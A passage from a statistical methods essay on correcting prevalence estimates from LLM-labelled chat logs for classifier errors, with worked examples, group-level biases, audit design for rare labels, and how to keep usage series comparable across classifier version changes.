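|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 75,400 | 32,300 | 107,700 |
| Not dissatisfied | 44,600 | 847,700 | 892,300 |
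| Total | 120,000 | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |

More than a third of the flags are wrong, and the classifier misses almost a third of the dissatisfied users. These errors partly cancel, so the total is only 12,300 too high. But if 30% of users were dissatisfied, the same classifier would flag 24.5%, and the total would be too low.

Errors also shrink measured differences. As long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the measured change is only 0.65 times the true change, so a rise from 10% to 30% would be measured as a rise from 11.5% to 24.5%.

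The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be 7.9%, and if it were 0.97, the share would be 13.4%. Small changes in specificity have a large effect because it applies to the large majority of users who are not dissatisfied. The corrected share can be negative if the classifier flags fewer chats than its assumed false-positive rate implies. The correction also divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when the classifier flags dissatisfied users and other users almost equally often. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the rates.

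### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It adds the classifier's average error in the audit sample, with the sign reversed, to its share for the whole log:

corrected share = flagged share in the log + average of (human label − classifier label) in the audit sample

A label is 1 for a dissatisfied user and 0 otherwise, so subtracting the classifier's label from the human label gives +1 for a missed case, −1 for a false flag and 0 for a correct label. If people read 500 random chats from the million and find that the classifier missed 16 dissatisfied users and wrongly flagged 22 others, the average difference is (16 − 22) / 500, or −1.2 percentage points. The corrected share is then 12.0 − 1.2 = 10.8%.

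A refined version gives the classifier a weight:

corrected share = human share in the audit + weight × (flagged share in the log − flagged share in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The best weight here is about 0.59. If the classifier flagged 14% of the audited chats, compared with 12% of the log, the audit would probably contain too many dissatisfied users, and the formula would lower the human share by 0.59 × 2 ≈ 1.2 points.

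Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the precision of each method. Their formulas give these margins for the dissatisfaction label:

| Method, with 500 audited chats | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the audit | 3.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 points |
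| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the classifier because its sensitivity estimate is based on only about 54 dissatisfied users. It is more useful when a larger study has already measured the error rates and those rates also hold for the new log.

The million labels reduced the margin from 2.7 points to 2.1. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 810 chats, so people had roughly 310 fewer chats to read. Labelling ten million would save hardly any more, and labelling only 10,000 would have reduced the margin to about 2.2 points. A better classifier would help far more. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the margin would be 1.0 point, which would take about 3,500 chats with human labels alone. Reaching the same margin with the original classifier would require an audit of about 2,300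 chats.

The basic method can also be worse than ignoring the classifier. For a label that applies to 10.8% of chats, this happens when the classifier is wrong on more than about 10% of all chats. The limit is lower for rarer labels. The weighted version avoids this by giving a poor classifier little weight.

### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions and to audits in which some chats are more likely to be chosen than others. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, set out the standard version before extending it. A small statistical model learns from the audited chats to predict the human label, using the classifier's label and other facts such as the chat's length or language. An unaudited chat keeps its prediction, and an audited chat receives a corrected label:

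corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

If a chat has a prediction of 0.2 and a one-in-ten chance of selection, and people judge the user dissatisfied (a label of 1), the corrected label is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8.2. It exceeds 1 because the chat also represents nine similar ones that nobody read. Across the log, the corrected labels give the right answer on average even if the predictions are poor, and the analyst can use them in a regression. To avoid overfitting, the model that predicts a chat's label must not have been trained on that chat.

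*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested prediction-powered correction and design-based supervised learning with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. Basic prediction-powered correction often did slightly worse than human labels alone when it used each model's chosen category. Using the model's probabilities for every category instead reduced the error by 3 to 21%. For design-based supervised learning, the reduction was only 0.6 to 4%, but with probabilities it did better than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Asking for probabilities takes little extra effort, so an analyst who plans to correct the totals should probably ask for them.

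### A correction applied to 17.7 million tweets

In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used prediction-powered inference on 17,666,756 German tweets. Qwen3-32B labelled each tweet as antagonising (treating someone as an enemy or insulting them), criticising, or neither. The researchers independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen tweets, disagreed on 256, and then settled those together.

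| Accounts | Audited tweets | Antagonising: classifier | Antagonising: corrected | Criticising: classifier | Criticising: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 34.2% | 32.7% | 16.8% | 21.1% |
| Left-leaning | 377 | 28.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 23.8% |
| Right-leaning | 344 | 46.2% | 48.8% | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| Neither camp assigned | 279 | 26.8% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 20.1% |

The corrected share of antagonising tweets has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. A margin based only on the number of tweets would have been 0.02 points, because it does not account for labelling errors.

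The main finding, that right-leaning accounts antagonise more, still holds after correction, with the gap between the camps growing from 17 points to 20. Comparisons with the unassigned accounts change much more. In the classifier's labels, these accounts antagonise almost as often as left-leaning ones, but the corrected gap is 9.5 points. Unassigned accounts also appear to criticise much less than right-leaning ones, but this difference disappears after correction. Pournaki and Olbrich could detect these errors only because they corrected each group's figures using audited tweets from that group.

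For their monthly series, they instead applied the average error from all 1,000 tweets to every month. Subtracting the same amount from each month cannot change a trend, so the reported rise in antagonising tweets, from 28% to 37% over a year, is still the classifier's estimate. If sensitivity and specificity were constant, the true rise would be larger than 9 points. But the error rates may have changed, because a month dominated by Covid may be easier or harder to label than one dominated by football. Comparing audited tweets from the two periods would help show whether they did.

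### Errors that differ between groups

Using the same error rates to correct two groups can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose 10% of users are dissatisfied in each of two countries, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.70 in both. Its specificity is 0.95 in the first country but 0.90 in the second, where it mislabels ordinary bluntness as annoyance. It flags 11.5% of users in the first country and 16% in the second, a false gap of 4.5 points. Applying the first country's error rates to both gives corrected shares of 10% and 16.9%, which widens the false gap to 6.9 points.

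Different error rates can also hide a real difference. If 15% of the second country's users were dissatisfied, and the classifier had a specificity of 0.95 but caught only 45% of the dissatisfied users, it would flag 11% of all users there. The second country would then appear to have a slightly lower rate of dissatisfaction than the first, even though its true rate is higher.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure when language models marked other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates to correct both sets of answers could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group, with its uncertainty, before using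 one correction for several groups. Similar values are not enough to justify a shared correction, because a lower sensitivity in one group can offset a higher specificity.

The safest approach is to audit each group separately, but this is expensive. If two countries both have the error rates of the original example, auditing 500 chats in each and using the best weighting gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference between them. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,500 audited chats per country. A company that compares 50 countries can't afford that many audits, so it should choose the most important comparisons before drawing the audit sample.

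### Rare labels

When a label is rare, a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the rules. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a million items contain 1,000 true cases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 999 other items, so its total of 1,899 is about 90% too high.

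The Rogan–Gladen formula would recover the right total from the exact error rates, but a small audit can't measure those rates precisely enough. A random sample of 500 items would contain 0.5 false positives on average and would have about a 60% chance of containing none. An analyst who found none and assumed a false-positive rate of zero would leave the total uncorrected. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. By that rule, the dissatisfaction label also needs correction, because its false-positive rate is 5% and its measured share is 12%.

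### Finding the cases the classifier missed

False positives are easy to find because the analyst only has to read flagged chats. In the Pinterest example, reading 500 of the 1,899 flagged items would establish the number of true cases among them to within about 70. The 100 missed cases are scattered among 998,101 unflagged items, so a random audit of 500 of those has only a 5% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the analyst can conclude only that missed cases make up no more than about 0.6% of the unflagged items, which is about 6,000 items, or six times the true total.

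Many analysts therefore read only flagged items, which can make a poor classifier look excellent. In Farahat's job postings, the false-positive rate was below 1%, but the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. It tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, the model's labels gave a pay gap of about 9%, compared with 15% after correction. If the model had missed the same number of jobs at random, the bias would have been only about a third as large.

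A better design is to divide the log into groups before sampling, such as flagged chats, borderline unflagged chats and the rest, and to audit a larger share of the groups where missed cases are likely. The analyst then weights each audited chat by the number of chats it represents. To continue the Pinterest example with invented figures, a separate risk score might identify 10,000 unflagged items that contain 80 of the 100 missed cases. Auditing 1,000 of these items would find about eight missed cases, each representing ten items.

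The audit must also sample from the other 988,000 or so unflagged items, because they contain the remaining 20 missed cases. If a sample of 1,000 of them happened to include one missed case, that case would count as nearly 1,000 and almost double the estimated total. When one item can change the estimate this much, a range or an upper limit is more informative than a single number.

Dobi and colleagues vary each item's chance of selection continuously. The chance rises with the item's number of views and with a risk score from existing safety models, and a minimum ensures that every item could be selected. The system then divides by the selection probability, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but not biased. They recommend measuring the language model's errors on items drawn in the same way, because a convenient set of test examples could give the wrong error rates.

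The audit design matters less for a more common label, such as dissatisfaction. Auditing 130 flagged and 370 unflagged chats would give a margin of error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a random audit. Auditing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged chats would be slightly worse than sampling at random, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged chats.

Before any audit, the analyst should also finish the prompt, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the audited chats. The people labelling should not see the outcome under study. In Farahat's test, labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden, although the evidence for this difference was inconclusive. An analyst studying whether dissatisfied users leave a service should likewise hide from the labellers whether each user came back.

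### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these corrections move the total towards the one that human labellers would have reached. Even random mistakes in their labels don't cancel out when a category is uncommon. If 10% of users are dissatisfied, and the labellers miss 20% of them and wrongly mark 5% of the others, the labellers' total will be 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. Prediction-powered inference will reproduce the 12.5%, with a margin of error that doesn't account for the labellers' mistakes.

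*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a study of labels for advertisements, warns that such a correction can pull a good model's estimates towards worse human ones, especially when readers disagree about a feature. The remedy it proposes requires a second, independent reader. Farahat found a milder version of the problem in the job postings, where the reference was a field that employers had filled in. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged as offering remote work, 86% did offer it according to their text.

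Where experts can settle disagreements, Chew and Williams propose three levels of labelling. The classifier labels everything, two people label a random sample, and an expert reviews part of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. In tests with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, when the ordinary human labels were informative, this reduced the error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The expert has to review some items on which the two people agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

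An expert's decision is less helpful when a text has no single correct reading, as is often true of satisfaction. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science papers and compared their own labels with those of 13 language models. Recent models agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among both people and models.

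Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement between models to find unclear texts, and reporting a range to reflect any remaining ambiguity. For example, if 8% of chats clearly show a dissatisfied user and another 6% could be read either way, the range is 8 to 14%. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a precise figure that depends on who settled the disagreements. But models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a text is clear.

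### How often labelling errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how labelling errors affect research findings. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a model-based result as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from human labels.

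GPT-4o's labels showed a statistically significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it in 31.7% of cases and reversed its direction in 4.3%. The study's overall error rate is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case, (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. The other strongest models had similar rates, while the smallest had about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. The share of published findings that are wrong also depends on how many of the differences researchers test are real, so it can't be calculated from these rates alone.

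Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, but high labelling accuracy did not rule them out. In one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when the few labelling errors fall mainly in one of the groups being compared. Human agreement on a task did not predict how often the conclusions were wrong.

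A dishonest researcher could distort results much more by choosing among models and prompts. At least one combination produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one hid the difference for 98.1% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to a prompt and analysis before the model that will do the labelling exists. In its trial, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result with the earlier model did not produce one with the next eligible model. Committing in advance makes it harder to search for a convenient result, but it doesn't correct errors that successive models share.

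### What the 21 remedies achieved

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that use human labels. The remedies differed in how the researchers chose texts for people to label, whether they combined the human labels with a model's, and how they chose the model.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, still produced false differences in 30 to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that has people label the texts the model is likely to get wrong, reduced it to the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false differences substantially.

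The corrections also made the analysis miss more real differences. The share missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were simply mixed. Much of this increase is unavoidable if the margin of error is to be accurate, since 100 human labels contain too little information to establish a small difference. On average, discarding the model's labels and using 1,000 human ones worked best, reducing the overall error rate to about 20%. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts, rather than always using GPT-4o, reduced the error rate by only about 4 percentage points.

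Wang and Li got more favourable results from correction, possibly because they used probabilities and newer models. However, they measured the size of errors in estimates rather than the number of wrong conclusions.

### Replies, and how chat logs differ

The main objection to the study is that it treats human labels as the truth. Dallas Card's reply, *Language Model Hacking*, argues that the best models may be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who labelled some datasets. Baumann and colleagues reduced this problem by removing texts that annotators disagreed on, but many of the datasets had only one label per text. Card also suggests that missed effects were so common partly because the original papers had searched for significant results. This point is weaker, because Baumann and colleagues generated the hypotheses themselves by splitting the texts by keyword or by facts such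 as the author's sex.

Nakamura and colleagues' results strengthen the objection about human labels, but the researchers measured agreement on individual texts rather than on the conclusions drawn from them. Testing the objection directly would require two independent teams of people to label the same texts and test the same hypotheses. If the teams often reached different conclusions, part of the 31% would come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the use of a language model. Newer models may also make fewer errors than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier.

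The study also did not test the labelling of chatbot users' intent or satisfaction. Its texts were mostly tweets, news articles, manifestos, essays and survey answers. A conversation is often longer and can contain several requests, which gives a classifier more ways to make mistakes.

The size of the datasets may matter even more. Each had at most 10,000 texts after sampling, and 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, so human labels alone had a good chance of reproducing the full result. In a log of a million chats, 1,000 labels would cover 0.1%. Uncorrected comparisons in a large log should miss fewer real differences, but they will turn small labelling biases into statistically significant results. With 50,000 chats in each group and a true prevalence of 10%, a false-positive rate one percentage point higher in one group creates a gap of 0.9 points, more than twice the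 margin of error.

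## Keeping a series comparable when the classifier model changes

A correction for labelling errors applies to one classifier version and one set of conversations, and both usually change over the course of a monthly series. When the series rises or falls, readers can't tell from the chart alone whether the users changed, their conversations took a different form, or the analyst switched to a different classifier.

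### Changes in users and in conversations

The mix of users shifts as a product spreads. OpenAI (2026) reports that users over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages in the first quarter of 2026. If older users ask less about homework, the share of homework messages falls even though nobody has changed their habits.

A series can change a lot for reasons other than a new labelling model. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing public collection of sessions in which programmers work with AI coding agents. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the number of software projects in the collection rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that programmers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Ordinary software calculates that share by comparing lines of code, so a new labelling model can't explain the rise. More likely causes are the new projects,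 better agents and a different mix of agents.

Conversations also change form. In its June 2026 report on Claude use, Anthropic found that people who write a blog post in its chat products typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. If a blogger switches from chat to Claude Code, a series that counts messages would show a thirteenth as much blogging, even though the blogger wants the same thing. A series can also overcount, because Claude Code splits a job into many smaller requests to the model, and each request gets its own task label in the data from Anthropic's developer interface.

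Keeping the same classifier version is not enough to keep a series comparable, because longer conversations can make an unchanged classifier less accurate. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says that each message is cut to 5,000 characters before labelling, so if users paste in longer documents, the classifier reads a smaller share of them. Suppose longer chats lower a dissatisfaction classifier's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 while its sensitivity stays at 0.70. If true dissatisfaction remains at 10.8%, the reported figure rises from 12% to 13.8%.

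### A rise that comes only from the classifier

Now suppose that the conversations stay the same and the analyst replaces the model. True dissatisfaction is still 10.8%. The old classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, reports:

0.108 × 0.70 + 0.892 × 0.05 = 12.0%

Its replacement has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and reports:

0.108 × 0.85 + 0.892 × 0.10 = 18.1%

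Reported dissatisfaction rises by half, although no user is any less happy.

The new classifier catches 85% of dissatisfied users instead of 70%, which helps a company that wants to find and read complaints. It also shrinks real changes less, to 0.75 times their true size instead of 0.65. But only about half of its flags are correct, compared with 63% for the old one. The two are about equally good for estimating the total. With 500 human-labelled chats and the best weighting, the margin of error is 2.1 points with the old classifier and 2.2 with the new one.

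Switching classifiers can also hide a real change. If the analyst had moved from the second classifier to the first while true dissatisfaction rose from 10.8% to 20%, the reported figure would have stayed at 18%.

### How much labels vary with the model, the prompt and the run

SWE-chat compared 9 to 11 models on the same items for each task, with two to four wordings of the prompt. For most labels, two of the researchers labelled 90 items independently, then settled their disagreements and added ten practice items to make a set of 100. The table shows how often models matched the human labels when each used its best wording.

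| Label | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Agreement between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a prompt asks for | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Kind of pushback from the user | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Any pushback at all | 69% | 83% | 94% |
| Type of user (such as "expert nitpicker") | 46% | 69% | 79% |
| Purpose of the software project | 55% | 81% | No independent labels |
| Audience of the software project | 69% | 84% | No independent labels |

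The models also rated each session's success from 0 to 100. Their agreement with human raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two human raters' agreement with each other was 0.50.

With 100 items, a gap of a few points between two models could be chance, but a gap like that between 46% and 69% is too large to be chance. The ranking of the models also depended on the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last at labelling the type of user and first at labelling session success. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the newer GPT-5.4 would have raised accuracy from 64% to 74% on the kind of pushback, but lowered it from 74% to 69% on what the user asks for in a prompt. Two models failed the pushback task altogether because they returned invalid labels. An analyst who applies several kinds of label to each conversation should therefore test a new model on each kind.

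Switching models can also change many labels even when accuracy stays the same. Two models that each match people on 70 of 100 items might agree with each other on all 100, or on as few as 40 if they make their mistakes on entirely different items.

Baumann and colleagues publish only each model's result with its best wording, so the table doesn't show how much the prompt matters. The scores would probably be more spread out if every model used the same wording, because a model that did badly with one wording could score better with another. Choosing the best wording on the same 100 items used for scoring also makes every score slightly too high.

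Differences between runs of the same classifier matter less for closed label sets. If a model labels a few borderline chats at random, its sensitivity and specificity already reflect that randomness. It lowers accuracy by about the same amount every month, so it adds a little noise but no trend.

Open-ended clusters are much less stable from run to run, and Anthropic warns that differences in their sizes can reflect randomness in the model's output. A cluster called "edit cover letters" in March may have no exact counterpart in April, so its size can't be tracked from month to month. Anthropic also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how it generates the descriptions, so more of the rarer uses could disappear from later results. To measure a trend, an analyst should use the same classifier version and a fixed list of categories to label every month's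 chats.

### Models that change under the same name

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can replace it without changing its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one chat model whose "underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated." An analyst who requests that model by its general name could get a new classifier mid-month without changing the prompt or code.

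A dated model name reduces this risk. The SWE-chat paper records that gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 labelled the types of user, with its reasoning effort set to low, which is enough detail for others to request the same model. But once a developer retires a hosted model, outside researchers can't rerun it to check old labels or compare it with its replacement.

### Version changes in OpenAI Signals

The first release of Signals, in February 2026, covered July 2024 to December 2025. According to OpenAI's method page, gpt-5-mini produced the labels. That model dates from August 2025, so OpenAI must have labelled at least the first year of messages retrospectively. OpenAI doesn't specify on that page whether it used the same snapshot throughout, but if it did, a change of model can't have caused any trend within this release.

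This strengthens one widely reported finding. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) presented the steady decline in work messages over those 18 months as a shift towards personal use. A change of classifier is unlikely to explain the decline, but part of it could still come from new kinds of user or from work moving to products that Signals leaves out.

OpenAI's public charts now run to September 2026 without giving a classifier version. Anyone comparing 2024 with late 2026 should therefore check the data dictionary from Chatterji and colleagues for the model's name and for whether OpenAI relabelled the earlier months. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* cites "refreshed" data files, which might mean new labels or only new months.

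OpenAI changed its sampling method between its 2025 paper and Signals. For the paper, it picked conversations at random and then one message from each, but for Signals it picks from all messages, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI says this alters some of the reported shares, and joining the two sources would create a false trend. Work makes up 27% of messages in the 2025 paper and 32.2% in a later Signals figure, which looks like a rise even though Signals itself shows a fall.

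Sampling alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose 27% of conversations are about work and have nine user messages each, while the rest have seven (the lengths are invented). Picking one message per conversation gives a work share of 27%. Picking from all messages gives:

(0.27 × 9) / (0.27 × 9 + 0.73 × 7) = 32.2%

OpenAI was more careful in handling changes over time in the system that logs messages for sampling. It weights each message so that every day counts in proportion to its true traffic. It reports that no weight exceeds 1.5 and that the overall effect is minor.

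### Version changes in the Anthropic Economic Index

Each Economic Index report uses new data. The January 2026 report describes its measures as the result of asking Claude specific questions about transcripts. "Claude" is the name of a model family and doesn't identify the version used, so readers comparing releases need to check each report's appendix for the exact model and prompt, and for whether Anthropic relabelled the older sample.

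The reports mostly discuss changes in use. In September 2025, Anthropic discussed eight months of change alongside more capable models, new product features and a broader group of users. These are plausible causes, but changes in the labelling could also have contributed.

The causes are hard to separate in Anthropic's March 2026 report, which compared about a week of Claude.ai conversations from February with a sample from November. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to students being on winter break and partly to new, more casual users.

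If some coursework had disappeared and nothing else had changed, personal use would have risen to 35 × 88 / 81 = 38%, which leaves four points to explain. New users can account for some of them, because in February personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations and 38% of those from people who had joined a year earlier. This is strong evidence that the two groups differ, since both figures come from one sample and don't depend on the November labels. But a six-point gap would raise the total by four points only if about two-thirds of all conversations had shifted from the older group to the newer one.

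Coding work was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which would have raised the personal share of the conversations left on Claude.ai. A new classifier version could have raised it too, by labelling as personal some conversations that the old version would have labelled as work. Relabelling the November sample with the February version would show whether this happened.

Statistical tests can't show whether a change in a series comes from the conversations or from a new classifier version. The average education needed to understand users' prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and Anthropic reports that the difference is highly significant. But with a million conversations, two classifier versions could easily produce an equally significant difference when labelling identical text.

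In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which is an improvement because one week can be unusual. On April 14, just before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample that included the deadline would have greatly exaggerated people's interest in tax. But a difference between the March and June reports may come from the change in sampling. The June report also added a label for what each conversation produced, such as a document or a recipe. To extend that label back to 2025, Anthropic would have to apply it to older conversations.

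In one of its projects with outside researchers, Anthropic drew a single sample for METR from a period that spanned the release of a new Claude model. This design avoids much of the problem. If one classifier version labels the whole sample, as a single run would normally ensure, a difference between chats from before and after the release can't come from a change of classifier.

### Comparing two classifier versions

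An analyst can prepare for a change of model from the first month by keeping three things:

1. A full record of the classifier version, including the dated model name, the prompt, the settings, and how much text the model reads. The record should also cover any software that alters the text first. OpenAI, for example, uses a language model to remove personal details before classification, and a new version of that tool would change what the classifier reads.
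2. A fixed set of human-labelled chats that nobody uses to improve the prompt. Relabelling it every month reveals silent updates. If two runs normally differ on 10 of 500 chats and a new run differs on 40, the model has probably changed.
3. A small, fresh audit sample from each period. The fixed set can't show whether newer conversations are harder to label, because its own conversations never change.

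When a new model arrives, the analyst labels the same recent chats with both versions. Suppose people also label 1,000 of these chats, and the classifiers have the error rates from the earlier example. All the counts are invented:

| | New version: flagged | New version: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: flagged | 105 (70 dissatisfied) | 16 (6 dissatisfied) | 121 |
| Old version: not flagged | 76 (22 dissatisfied) | 803 (10 dissatisfied) | 879 |
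| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The new version flags 76 chats that the old one didn't, but not 16 that the old one did. The break in the series is therefore a net increase of 60 chats, or 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Comparing the versions needs no human labels, so the analyst could run both on 100,000 chats and reduce the margin to about 0.2 points.

Based on the human labels, about three-quarters of the increase consists of mistakes. The new version finds 22 dissatisfied users that the old one missed and misses 6 that the old one found, a net gain of 16. It also adds 54 false flags and removes 10, a net increase of 44. People would have to read only the 92 chats on which the versions disagree to work this out.

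The 92 chats on which the versions disagree aren't enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity, because both versions also missed the same ten dissatisfied users and wrongly flagged the same 35 others. People also have to label random samples of the chats on which the versions agree. In this example, they labelled every chat and found 108 dissatisfied users. The old version caught 76 of them (70%) and the new one caught 92 (85%), but specificity fell from 95% to 90%. When the Rogan–Gladen formula is applied with each version's own error rates, it gives the same estimate for both, 10.8% of users dissatisfied.

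The analyst should decide what would justify switching models before seeing the new model's totals. Otherwise a company could test several models and adopt the one that produces the highest satisfaction rate. A reasonable rule would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each label, including within each group or language that the study compares.

### Relabelling the past or marking a break

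If the old conversations still exist, it is usually best to relabel them with the new version. A random sample from each month is enough. For a label that the new version applies to 18% of chats, a monthly sample of 10,000 chats gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Relabelling two years of these samples, or 240,000 chats, would cost roughly $110 at the rate Anthropic paid in 2024 to have a model read each conversation. The analyst should keep the old labels too, so that readers can see how much the series changed.

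Adjusting the new figures by the size of the break works only while the true share stays near its level at the time of the switch. Suppose true dissatisfaction later rises to 30%, where the new version gives 32.5% and the old one would have given 24.5%. Subtracting the original 6-point difference gives 26.5%, which is higher than the old version's figure, and dividing by 1.5 (the original ratio of 18% to 12%) gives 21.7%, which is lower. Correcting for the new version's measured error rates gives the true 30%, provided that those rates haven't changed.

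If neither relabelling nor correction is possible, the analyst should end the old line on the chart and start a new one, and should not calculate a change between the two. If both versions of the classifier can label the month of the switch, the chart should show both figures for that month, such as 12% and 18%, so that readers don't mistake the difference for a change in users.

### A fixed open-weight model or a stronger hosted one

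Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model. Its developer cannot update or retire the analyst's copy, and the copy can run inside a company's own systems without sending conversations elsewhere. Outside researchers benefit most, since a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can keep its own retired models running internally.

The accuracy gap between open-weight and hosted models depends on the label. In the SWE-chat tests, the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-27b was the most accurate at identifying what a prompt asks for, at 76% compared with 74% for the best hosted model. On the purpose of a software project, the best open-weight model reached 66% and the best hosted one 81%. For pushback, the researchers chose the small open-weight model Qwen-3.5-9b over GPT-5.4 despite its lower accuracy (67% against 74%). The classifier had to read everything in the session before each prompt, so GPT-5.4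 would have cost much more.

A fixed model also becomes outdated. People will start to use new products and slang that were not in its training data, and sessions may grow longer than its input limit. For a long series, a sensible compromise is to use the fixed model for the trend and run a stronger hosted model on part of each month's sample. If the two models' totals start to diverge, either one of the models has changed or the conversations have become harder for one of them to label, and a new human audit can show which. For a rare label or a one-off estimate, accuracy matters more than continuity, so the stronger model is usually the better choice.

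### When the old logs are gone

Companies delete conversations to protect privacy, and users delete their own. OpenAI's sample for Signals leaves out deleted conversations and those from deactivated or banned accounts. If OpenAI relabelled messages from July 2024 two years later, some of the original messages would be missing, probably not at random, because people may be more likely to delete personal chats.

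If the company has kept the old label for each message, the analyst can measure how much deleted chats affect the results. Suppose the old classifier flagged 12% of a month's chats, but only 10% of those that survive. Deletion alone has lowered the figure by 2 points. The analyst should compare the two classifiers on the surviving chats only, and report the 2-point drop separately.

If none of the old conversations were kept, the old totals may still be usable. If the old model was audited at the time, the analyst can use the error rates from that audit to correct the published totals. If it wasn't audited but still runs, the analyst can measure its error rates on current chats. The analyst then has to assume that the rates were similar in the past, and should report a range because the corrected share depends heavily on specificity.

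If the old model is also gone, an analyst can still directly compare its saved labels for a public dataset such as WildChat with the new version's labels. This can show that the two versions differ, but it gives only a rough idea of the size of the break in a private log, because WildChat's users are unusual. An analyst who must delete logs should first ask some users for permission to keep their chats as a permanent test set. If there is no audit, no working model and no shared test set, the only honest choice is to mark a break in the series.
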